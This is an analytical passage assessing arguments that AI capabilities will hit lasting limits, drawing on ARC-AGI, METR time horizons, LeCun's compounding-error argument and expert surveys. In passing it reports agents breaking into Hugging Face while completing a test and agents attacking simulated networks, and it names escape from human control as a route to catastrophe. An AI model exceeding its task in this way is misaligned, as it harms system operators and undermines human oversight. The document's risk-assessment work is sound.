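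Instruction-tuned models solved many tasks without examples, largely the same ones that base models solved with examples. Lu and colleagues therefore suggested that instruction tuning lets a model use in-context learning without being shown any examples. The overlap is limited evidence for a shared mechanism. If both kinds of model learned from the same text, they would probably find the same tasks easy whatever the mechanism.

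Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, followed this up by instruction-tuning 90 models from the LLaMA-2 and Mistral families. The tuned models' results correlated with those of their base models when the base models were given examples. Bigoulaeva and colleagues suggest that the original training data limit what a tuned model can solve. But a correlation cannot establish a limit, because the scores would correlate perfectly even if tuning doubled a model's score on every task. The researchers did not rely on a direct comparison of the scores, because the tuned models had seen much more relevant data.

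Bonial and colleagues point out that base models in the Bath and Darmstadt study failed at abstract reasoning without examples but could do it with them. They illustrate this with a puzzle about the order of five books on a shelf. The study is therefore about what it takes to bring out an ability, and gives little support to the claim that the ability is missing.

The University of Bath's press release, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity*, went much further, saying that language models remain "inherently controllable, predictable and safe" and are highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills. Harish Tayyar Madabushi, one of the researchers, explains the reasoning in a University of Bath blog post, *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity* (2025). He argues that a model that completes tasks from examples needs clear and explicit instructions, and so lacks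 autonomy. He does consider AI-written propaganda an urgent threat.

This argument doesn't cover misuse, because a malicious person can supply the instructions. It is also weak for agents, which can depend on instructions and still do harm that nobody asked for. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were following instructions to complete a test. The argument also doesn't show that models are "predictable", since we can know that larger models are better at in-context learning without knowing which tasks the next model will learn. Tayyar Madabushi adds that there is no indication that even a completely different technology could pose an existential threat, but experiments on language models cannot support that claim.

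Lu and colleagues did not test models trained by reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, or models with tools. The survey questions whether their findings are still relevant, given the progress of later models such as OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Tayyar Madabushi has since narrowed his claims. His paper with Bonial and colleagues, in a version dated October 2026, limits its claims to text-only models and excludes agents and systems with tools. Some of its evidence about text-only models is also old. It cites a test of spotting a social blunder in which children aged 9 to 11 scored 0.82 and the best models, versions of Flan-T5 tested in 2023, scored 0.4.

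### What an ARC-AGI puzzle tests

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus in 2019 to test abstraction more directly. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured input and output grids. In an invented example, every input contains several shapes, and its output is the same grid with the largest shape coloured red. The solver must work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. Solving the puzzles requires no language or specialist knowledge, only basic notions such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside.

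There are now three versions, which the ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by Chollet, describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

| Version | Introduced | What the solver has to do | Typical time for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Find a rule in a few pairs of grids | 30 seconds |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Combine several rules or steps, in the same format | 5 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Learn a game by playing it, with no instructions or stated goal | A few minutes for most games |

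ARC-AGI tests whether a system can extract a rule and apply it, but not whether it can pick the best of many ideas, so a perfect score would answer only part of the sceptic's claim. A solver can also partly verify any proposed rule by checking it against the puzzle's examples. According to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the best entries in the 2025 competition repeatedly proposed, checked and refined solutions.

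The foundation reports that base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, which fits the sceptic's account of imitation. Models that reason at length before answering did much better. A pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76 per cent on its low setting and 88 per cent on its high one.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0 per cent in May 2025 to 95.0 per cent in September 2026. The September figure is OpenAI's own, from a table in *GPT-6 Astra*. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent with a small model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent in July 2026.

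In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. It has to discover what each action does and what counts as winning. Every game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine lessons from the earlier ones. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the scoring formula used at launch:

score for a level = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

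The human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. A system that needs twice as many actions as that player gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. A system could therefore finish every level and still score only 7.8 per cent, if it took about 3.6 times as many actions as the human. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got that score, and the newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, took it to mean that the model solved fewer than one game in ten, which the score alone doesn't establish.

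### What the gap between harnesses means

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses the memory features that the model's developer built. For OpenAI's models, it preserves the hidden reasoning between moves and compresses the history of a long game.

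| Model | Date | Standard harness | Developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | March 2026 | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The result for GPT-6 Astra comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Each column shows the best score at any reasoning setting. With the memory features, the model scored 96.7 per cent even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", well above its best score on the standard harness. The 99.9 per cent run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

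The 37-point gap shows how much a player loses when it has to reconstruct its understanding of a game from its own notes. It cannot reflect a difference in what Astra had learned in training, because the model and the games were the same. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies, but the higher score matters more for a claim that current systems cannot do something, because current systems include the software around the model.

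Elicitation can go too far if the people who build the harness solve the puzzle themselves. In one test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-built harness and scored 97.1 per cent on a known game and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. Chollet draws a sensible distinction, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general settings available to every customer, but rejects software that contains knowledge of the test.

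Comparisons between models should stay within one column of the table. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which exaggerated the improvement. Even GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores, 7.8 and 38.3 per cent, may not be directly comparable. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a tripling, but the second score is nearly five times the first, so they may come from different sets of games.

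With the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, who needed no experience with puzzles. The median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten players. The conditions also differed, since people tried about nine games in a 90-minute session, roughly ten minutes each, and the count of actions doesn't measure how much a player thinks between moves. Still, Astra recorded the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own and used it to plan its moves, rather than winning by trying everything.

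### Training on similar puzzles

ARC Prize keeps its official test puzzles private, so a model cannot memorise the answers. But a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of these, a private puzzle may closely resemble one from training. In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize says it believes this has happened with the first two versions of the test, deliberately or not. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor its colour code.

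The format of ARC-AGI-3 was public before Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5. On Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzles, the model improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who built Witness, says this pattern is consistent with the model having been trained on similar games, although his test cannot establish what Anthropic trained it on.

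The same caution applies to Astra, which OpenAI released two months later. Training on similar games would make its result weaker evidence about other kinds of problems, though the result would still have value, because Astra had to work out the rules of games it had not seen. ARC Prize regards Astra as meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that it is AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals.

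### Right answers from unintended rules

Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute has examined how models reach their answers, using a simpler set of puzzles called ConceptARC. The 480 test items cover 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that people got 91 per cent of them right and GPT-4 got 25 per cent.

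In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They asked each model for the rule as well as the finished grid. With the grids written as numbers, o3 got 77.1 per cent right at its medium setting. People got 73.0 per cent right on their first attempts.

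The correct answer to one puzzle is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude instead took the colours that appeared least often, sorted them by code number and returned the one with the second-lowest number. This rule happened to fit the examples and gave the right answer, but it depends on code numbers that the designers assigned arbitrarily. About 27 per cent of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. The share was similar for Gemini, about 19 per cent for Claude and about 7 per cent for people.

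A model's stated rule might not be the one it used, but the rule matched the grid in over 90 per cent of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked. With Python tools, o3 solved at most about 55 per cent of the items by an intended rule. The figure for people is less certain, because the researchers could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules behind people's correct answers. It is between 54 per cent, if none of those rules was intended, and 68 per cent, if all of them were. People probably did better than o3, but it is unclear by how much.

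People had seen the puzzles as pictures, and when the models were also given pictures, their scores fell sharply. Without tools, o3 solved only 5.6 per cent of the puzzles at its medium setting. With tools, it solved 29.2 per cent but stated an intended rule for 40.0 per cent. The score underestimated o3's grasp of the rules because it often found the right rule but drew the grid incorrectly.

In a preliminary test on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&". This should not affect a solver that understands the rule, but the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell substantially. As with Gemini's colour code, the result suggests that the model was familiar with the usual format from training.

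ConceptARC is small, and its puzzles have been public since 2023. To address both weaknesses, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, including Beger and Yi, generated 1,600 new puzzles for *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) and checked each by hand. Every puzzle has three examples and ten test grids, so a shortcut that works on one grid will probably fail on another. The best of the openly available models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5 per cent of the grids. No model solved all ten grids in 24 per cent or more of the puzzles.

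If Qwen solved either all or none of the grids in each puzzle, it would get all ten right on about 63 per cent of the puzzles. If its errors were independent and equally likely on every grid, the figure would be about 1 per cent. The actual figure falls in between, suggesting that Qwen solves some puzzles reliably but applies other rules inconsistently or finds rules that only partly work. It did well on finding the centre of a grid (83 per cent) and badly on counting (33 per cent).

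Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal states. Puzzles that involve the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, produced similar states even when their rules and scenes differed. The models did not group puzzles as clearly by broader concepts such as "inside and outside". This is evidence that the models abstract, though not always in the ways the puzzle designers intended. The study did not include the largest commercial models.

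### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple compared models that reason at length with standard versions on puzzles that they could make harder step by step, for example by adding disks or blocks. The standard models did as well or better on easy puzzles while using less computing, and the reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero. The researchers concluded that reasoning had delayed the collapse without removing a fundamental limitation.

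*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that models can produce only a limited amount of text, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that a problem with a long solution is not necessarily hard. Its human author credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, but anyone can check whether the puzzles have solutions.

The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, illustrates the objection about length. Moving N disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, and one simple procedure produces them all. Suppose a model knows the procedure but gets one move in a thousand wrong.

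| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Practically zero |

The model's score would collapse even though its understanding of the procedure had not changed. To avoid mistaking a low score for a lack of understanding, the *Comment* recommends accepting solutions in different forms, such as a short program that prints all the moves.

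The objections make a score of zero weaker evidence that a model can't reason, but they don't show that the models reason well. Carrying out a long procedure without mistakes is also an ability, and a cyberattack or an attempt to escape human control may require it. Current systems that lack this ability can often compensate by writing a program or checking their work, but Shojaee and colleagues' comparison of models with and without long reasoning did not address this.

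### Failures and high scores as evidence

Sceptics are mistaken when they treat a machine's single failure as an inability to abstract. People got 27 per cent of the ConceptARC items wrong at the first attempt, and nobody concludes from this that people cannot abstract. On ARC Prize's leaderboard in July 2026, no leading model had got past the first level of one game. When OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the same game with its memory features switched on, the model solved all six levels.

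Repeated failure is better evidence, but it only sets an upper bound. If a system fails 20 independent attempts at a task, one can be 95 per cent confident that its success rate is below about 14 per cent. A 10 per cent success rate would be of little use to somebody with only one chance, but enough for somebody who can make many attempts and check which ones worked. Repeated failure therefore supports the capability-limits argument only if the bound is too low for the particular route to catastrophe and the testers tried at least as hard as an attacker would.

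Treating a high score as proof of an ability is the opposite error. A score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence that Astra can learn the rules of small, self-contained games. Inferring that it can also find the best idea in a collection of essays means assuming that the ability carries over to problems with no fixed rules and no clear way to win. The results on Witness and with altered symbols are reasons to test that assumption each time.

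But evidence that a system relies on a shortcut does not show that the system is safe. It could still break into a network with a crude trick that its designers never intended. A shortcut limits the danger only if it fails on the targets that matter, and testers can find that out only by trying it on targets that differ from those in training.

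## Judging whether a limit will last

Premise (3), the forecast that no system anyone builds soon will have ability C, needs a reason to expect today's failures to continue. Three questions help to judge such a reason:

1. **Does it name a mechanism?** "Machines lack common sense" only describes a failure. "Every wrong word makes a correct answer less likely" explains one, and somebody can check the explanation.
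2. **What does it rule out?** A useful claim names something that systems of a certain kind will not do, either by some date or for as long as developers keep to a certain method.
3. **Has that since happened?** To answer this, one has to look at the newest systems and at the sceptic's latest version of the claim.

### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he announced his departure in November 2025, has proposed one of the clearest mechanisms. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Suppose every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that the model never gets back. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then:

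P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1 per cent, the formula gives 37 per cent at 100 tokens and almost zero at 1,000. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) expresses the decay as a half-life of about 70 tokens for an error rate of 1 per cent and 700 for 0.1 per cent. According to PPC Land, LeCun put the formula on his slides for a seminar and concluded that the problem could not be fixed.

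The algebra is correct, but Miranda points out that it assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no repairs. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman. Fridman asked whether a model might correct itself because its training data pull it back towards the truth.

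How much repair helps depends on when errors can be repaired. If a checker immediately corrects nine errors in ten, the effective error rate falls to 0.1 per cent and the chance of success at 1,000 steps rises to 37 per cent. That chance still falls as the task gets longer, and by 10,000 steps it is close to zero. Miranda describes a different system, which can go off track and return later. If it leaves the track with probability e at each step and returns with probability r, its chance of being on track settles at r / (r + e). With e at 1 per cent and r at 9 per cent, that is 90 per cent, however long the task.

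| Steps | No repair | Nine errors in ten corrected at once | Return possible later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 93% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 0.005% | 90% |

The last column counts only whether the system is on track at the end. That suits a program or a proof, which an agent can revise before anybody uses it, but not mistakes that can't be undone, such as ruining a laboratory sample or sending a message that gives the sender away. Miranda suggests testing which curve applies by comparing models that have a verifier with models that don't.

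AISI's December test on a hardened network provides some evidence that AI systems can recover from their mistakes. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours, so even at one token a second, the model would have produced about 55,000 tokens. To succeed even half the time without repairing any mistakes, it would have needed an error rate below one in 80,000 tokens. The model more plausibly made many mistakes and recovered from them, since the agents in that test repaired their own tools as they went. LeCun's formula therefore still applies to tasks where a mistake can't be seen or can't be undone, but he was wrong to conclude that the problem has no fix in tasks where the system can see what went wrong.

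### Time horizons and reliability

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, has each model attempt them, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people took. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR updates the results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

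| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours |

The horizon grew at least 270-fold in three years, but the individual values are much less certain than the trend. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. Two months later, METR (2026) reported that correcting its statistical model had cut the 50 per cent horizons of recent systems by up to 20 per cent. The values for the first four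 models in the table predate that correction.

METR is running out of hard tasks. When a model solves nearly all of them, there are few failures to show where its success rate drops, so small choices in the analysis can change the result a lot. METR therefore says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The figure for Mythos Preview shows that the model passed 16 hours, but not by how much.

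A 50 per cent success rate is also a low standard. In February 2026, before the correction, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes for 50 per cent success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80 per cent. It could do some tasks that take a person almost two working days, but it failed about one in five tasks that take a person an hour.

These figures also bear on LeCun's formula. If a model had the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, a 50 per cent horizon of 14.5 hours would imply an 80 per cent horizon of 4 hours 40 minutes. The measured value was less than a quarter of that. Opus 4.6 failed at short tasks more often than it would have if errors compounded at a constant rate, so its success rate must have fallen more slowly as tasks got longer. This may be partly because tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty for a machine.

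The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has warned about unreliability for over a decade. According to The Decoder, he thinks statistical prediction reproduces the patterns of language without real understanding of causality or logic. He recommends combining neural networks with symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. The gap between the two horizons supports his complaint that a system can do impressive work and still be unreliable.

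Reliability still lags behind peak performance, but both have risen, so the evidence gives less support to a forecast that reliability will stay where it is. AISI calculated in May 2026 that METR's 80 per cent horizon was doubling about every 4.2 months. At that pace, it would reach the old 50 per cent horizon after about 16 months, although the 50 per cent horizon would have grown further by then.

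Current systems already contain some of the symbolic machinery Marcus asks for, because they can write and run programs or call a proof checker. Their successes therefore don't refute his claim about neural networks on their own, and may even support his recommendation. But a sceptic can't use his claim to defend premise (3) if developers are already adding the part he says is missing. In September 2026 Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, and he may well be right, but a system doesn't have to be AGI to attack a computer network.

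Factual errors have also persisted. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked a panel of 24 experienced researchers to assess the field. The report (AAAI, 2025) called factual accuracy and trustworthiness the largest topic of AI research and said that most scientists did not expect a solution soon. The mistakes in OpenAI's October manuscripts are consistent with that forecast.

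### Learning from the physical world

LeCun now puts more weight on another argument. In a debate with the physicist and Google researcher Adam Brown, reported by The Decoder, he said that predicting the next token works for language because a dictionary contains a finite number of words. A video has no such list of possible continuations. Researchers spent 20 years trying to predict video pixel by pixel, and in his view they failed because most of the detail is unpredictable. He proposes systems that learn an abstract description of a situation and predict how that description will change. Similarly, a person planning to cross a room doesn't calculate every muscle movement. JEPA, an architecture he has worked on, is an example of such a system.

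He supports this with a comparison. A large language model trains on roughly 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read. A four-year-old has seen about 10¹⁴ bytes through the optic nerve, roughly as much data as the largest models receive, and has learned that objects fall and continue to exist when out of sight. The reported numbers don't quite fit together, because at the stated rate of 20 megabytes a second, a child would reach 10¹⁴ bytes after about 1,400 hours, far less than four years. The comparison suggests that children get something from seeing and acting that text doesn't supply, but it doesn't show that they learn from less data, since in either case the child receives at least as many bytes as the model.

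AAAI's panel went further in its chapter on robots and other embodied systems, arguing that watching video cannot teach an agent how to act, because only an agent that intervenes can test and revise its ideas about causes. But it also saw no intrinsic obstacle to machines matching human performance in the physical world.

LeCun argues that systems that learn from text alone can't gain human-like physical understanding. In the debate, he pointed out that no robot could clear a dinner table or fill a dishwasher. This limit has lasted better than the one he derived from compounding errors, and physical ability remains the clearest gap in current systems. Brown replied that models had solved Mathematical Olympiad problems absent from their training data and that he saw no sign of saturation. His examples come from mathematics, where physical understanding matters little, so he didn't answer LeCun's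 point about the dinner table.

LeCun also argued that language models pose no existential threat at present because they cannot really plan. Agents have since carried out 32-step attacks on simulated networks, so that premise is much weaker than the one about physical understanding. The agents may do this without anything LeCun would call a world model, but taking over a real network would harm its operator just as much either way.

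LeCun also doesn't believe that the limit applies to AI in general. In September 2026 he still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the magazine Alliancy, but he had left Meta to found a company that would pursue a different path. If it succeeds, a leading sceptic will have helped build the ability that current systems lack. His confidence about that future rests on hard-coded goals and guardrails, so it depends on alignment working, not on AI reaching a technical plateau.

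### Scale and data

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (July 2025) argued that developers were not close to dangerous systems because training with more data, parameters and computing power was giving diminishing returns. It said that giving models more time to reason had brought smaller gains than before, mostly in science, mathematics, logic and coding, where answers are clear enough for reinforcement learning. The essay found no sign that the rapid improvement of 2022 and 2023 was continuing.

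Diminishing returns are real, but they don't necessarily slow progress in abilities. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing cuts a model's error rate by a fifth. Three such increases, or a thousandfold, roughly halve the error rate, and halving it again requires another thousandfold increase. Yet in LeCun's formula, halving a small error rate doubles the length of task that a system can complete at a given success rate. A small gain per step can therefore make a large difference to a long task, provided developers can afford the computing.

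Developers can also find improvements elsewhere. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and OpenAI's o1 about 142 in December 2024. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, a month after the Brookings essay, and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. The gain was about 9 points a year between the first two models and about 16 between the last two. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had grown about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before.

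So the forecast of an overall slowdown failed, at least on tests of this kind. The index has no natural unit and doesn't measure abilities that benchmarks miss. The essay's observation that reinforcement learning helps most where answers are easy to check has held up much better. It fits the models' success on formal proofs and the agents' failure on open-ended research questions in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

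A related argument is that limited data will hold AI back, since people have written only so much text. This limit rules out indefinite progress by imitation, but a system could still improve using data from its own attempts, as long as real-world results or a verifier show which attempts worked. Brookings cites the researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, who expect major advances to come from such experience. The shortage is therefore likely to last longest in fields without a fast verifier.

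*METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post, makes a better forecast of a slowdown because it gives a mechanism and a date. It estimated that METR's horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. Developers can expand a small item in a budget very quickly, but once it is large it can only grow about as fast as the budget itself. Epoch's index showed no slowdown up to September 2026, and METR's horizons can't show whether growth has slowed while the tasks are too easy, so it is not yet clear whether the forecast is right.

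### Learning after deployment

People keep learning while they work, but a language model's network normally stays fixed after training, so what it works out for one user is lost in the next conversation unless the software stores it. *Continual Learning*, a 2025 essay, regards this ability to keep learning as the missing piece of AGI. It discusses a definition by Hendrycks and colleagues that divides general intelligence into human cognitive abilities, and notes that AI had made effectively no progress on storing long-term memories. The essay concludes that this gap makes it impossible to predict when AGI will arrive, which is a more cautious claim than saying it won't arrive soon.

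The limit has largely held, but software has worked around part of it. For instance, the memory features that helped GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 keep a record of the game without changing the network. That kind of record may be enough for an attack that lasts a few days. It is a poor substitute for the years of practice that turn a student into a surgeon, because the system has to reread it each time and can't absorb it as skill. Developers can also train a new version on what earlier ones did, so models can improve from one version to the next even if individual copies don't learn.

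Bouchard (2025), in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, makes the much broader claim that language models have made no progress on hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation or reliability. This was close to the truth for continual learning, but the growth of METR's 80 per cent horizon suggests progress on reliability, as does Astra's ability to learn unfamiliar games for generalisation. Bouchard could correctly reply that none of these problems is solved, but it remains unclear how much of each solution a dangerous system would need.

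### Claims that general intelligence is impossible

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make the most ambitious argument for a lasting limit in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They hold that AGI is mathematically impossible on any hardware. They argue that a computer can only run a model of something, and that mathematics can model complex systems only in part. A complex system in their sense has interdependent parts, never settles into equilibrium and keeps changing the conditions under which it operates. They count human beings in their natural and social surroundings among such systems.

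The formal core of their case is that these systems are non-ergodic, which means that the average over time for one individual can differ from the average over many individuals. They illustrate it with a gamble described by Peters. In each round a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5 per cent a round:

(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

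But a player who wins as often as he loses shrinks his wealth by about 5 per cent a round:

√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949

After 100 rounds, the average wealth is about 131 times the original stake because a few extremely lucky players raise the average. The typical player has about half a per cent of their original stake left. Landgrebe and Smith add that real complex systems are less regular than this example.

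Machine learning models trained on past data may therefore fail on new cases. Training reduces a model's errors on examples from one distribution, and the low error rate carries over reliably only to new cases from the same distribution. Human life keeps producing cases from a different one, so Landgrebe and Smith conclude that good results in training don't guarantee good results in the future.

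They answer two well-known objections. The first is that a large enough neural network can, by a known theorem, approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. They reply that the theorem doesn't show that training will find the right network, or that a changing world contains a fixed function to find. The second is that the brain is a physical system, so a sufficiently powerful computer could simulate it. They reply that nobody can write down the necessary equations or measure the initial state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, and that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one course of events and couldn't predict an open environment.

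These replies weaken the claim that AGI *must* be possible, but they don't show that it is impossible. A system can succeed in most cases without a guarantee, and people also have to act on past experience in a changing world. A machine doesn't have to model a person to outperform one. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without a model of his brain. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models can work well, and even call language models very effective in software engineering if people carefully review their output. Their argument rules out a model of the *whole* of human cognition, but a partial model could be enough for a machine to make people dependent on it or to attack a network.

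Landgrebe and Smith also reject the evidence from benchmarks. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. Its researchers had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some models could also reproduce reference solutions from memory. Memorised solutions raise a score, while tests that reject correct programs lower it. When SWE-bench Pro, which includes private code, was released, leading models scored about 23 per cent on it, compared with more than 70 per cent for similar models on the older set. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that harder tasks explain part of the difference.

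Their warning is a good reason to distrust small differences between scores. But it can't explain away an AI system solving an open mathematical conjecture, because no training data contained the answer, or taking over a simulated network, because the system either controls the machines or doesn't.

In *The Myth of AGI*, a 2025 paper on digital governance, Mueller calls AGI an unscientific myth and traces the scenarios of doom to three related fallacies. If he is right that the term has no clear meaning, then a prediction that AGI will or won't arrive in 2030 has no clear meaning either. His objection also doesn't apply to most of the routes to catastrophe, because one can describe the abilities they require without the word "AGI".

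### What experts expect

Sceptics often cite the AAAI report, in which 76 per cent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. Brookings describes them as 76 per cent of the 475 researchers surveyed, but probably fewer answered this question, because respondents chose which topics to answer. For example, slightly over 55 per cent took the questions on reasoning and 31 per cent those on embodied AI. About a fifth of all respondents were students, 67 per cent gave academia as their main affiliation and 19 per cent worked in corporate research.

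The question's wording limits what the result shows more than the sample does. The question was about whether a method would work, not when AGI would arrive or how dangerous it would be. A respondent who expected a new approach to produce AGI within five years could have given the same answer as one who expected it to take a century. It is also unclear whether "current approaches" included reinforcement learning on long reasoning, which was just becoming important when AAAI carried out the study, between summer 2024 and spring 2025. In the part on reasoning, 61.8 per cent of respondents estimated that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. That is closer to Marcus's position than to a belief that machines will never reach that level.

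The survey is therefore fair evidence that many researchers doubted scale alone would be enough. But developers have not relied on scale alone, so the survey is weak evidence for premise (3).

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it does arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding forecasting record, in 2047. The institute's standard for AGI was demanding, requiring AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

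In another report that year, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to move experts' predicted dates somewhat earlier but not to ignore them, since experts may underestimate how fast test scores rise and still be right that high scores take a long time to lead to competent work in every occupation.

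### How much failed predictions count

A simple calculation shows how far several failed forecasts of lasting limits justify dismissing the next one. Suppose a sceptic is equally likely to be a good judge of limits, whose forecasts come true 80 per cent of the time, or a poor one, whose forecasts come true 20 per cent of the time. Before seeing any results, we should give the sceptic's next forecast a 50 per cent chance of coming true.

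| Failed forecasts so far | Chance that the sceptic is a good judge | Chance that the next forecast comes true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 32% |
| 2 | 6% | 24% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 20% |

The failures quickly destroy confidence in the judge, but the chance that the next forecast is right never drops below 20 per cent, because even a poor judge is sometimes right. In reality, the failures are also not independent. Several sceptics may have made the same mistake, such as assuming that models would never have tools. If four forecasts failed because of one wrong assumption, they should count more like one failure than four.

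The record is also easy to distort. News outlets report when AI systems master a benchmark, but rarely report that robots still can't do the washing-up, so a list of famous failed predictions will leave out many limits that held. The record should also include predictions of rapid progress. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years. When that period ended in 2023, GPT-4 had a time horizon of a few minutes.

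A new claim that comes with its own mechanism deserves to be judged on its merits, even if the person making it has a poor record. LeCun's mistake about compounding errors is weak evidence about whether machines can learn physical skills from text, because the two claims depend on different facts. But if a sceptic only replaces the last task machines couldn't do with a slightly harder one, without explaining why it is different, the earlier failed predictions are the best evidence available.

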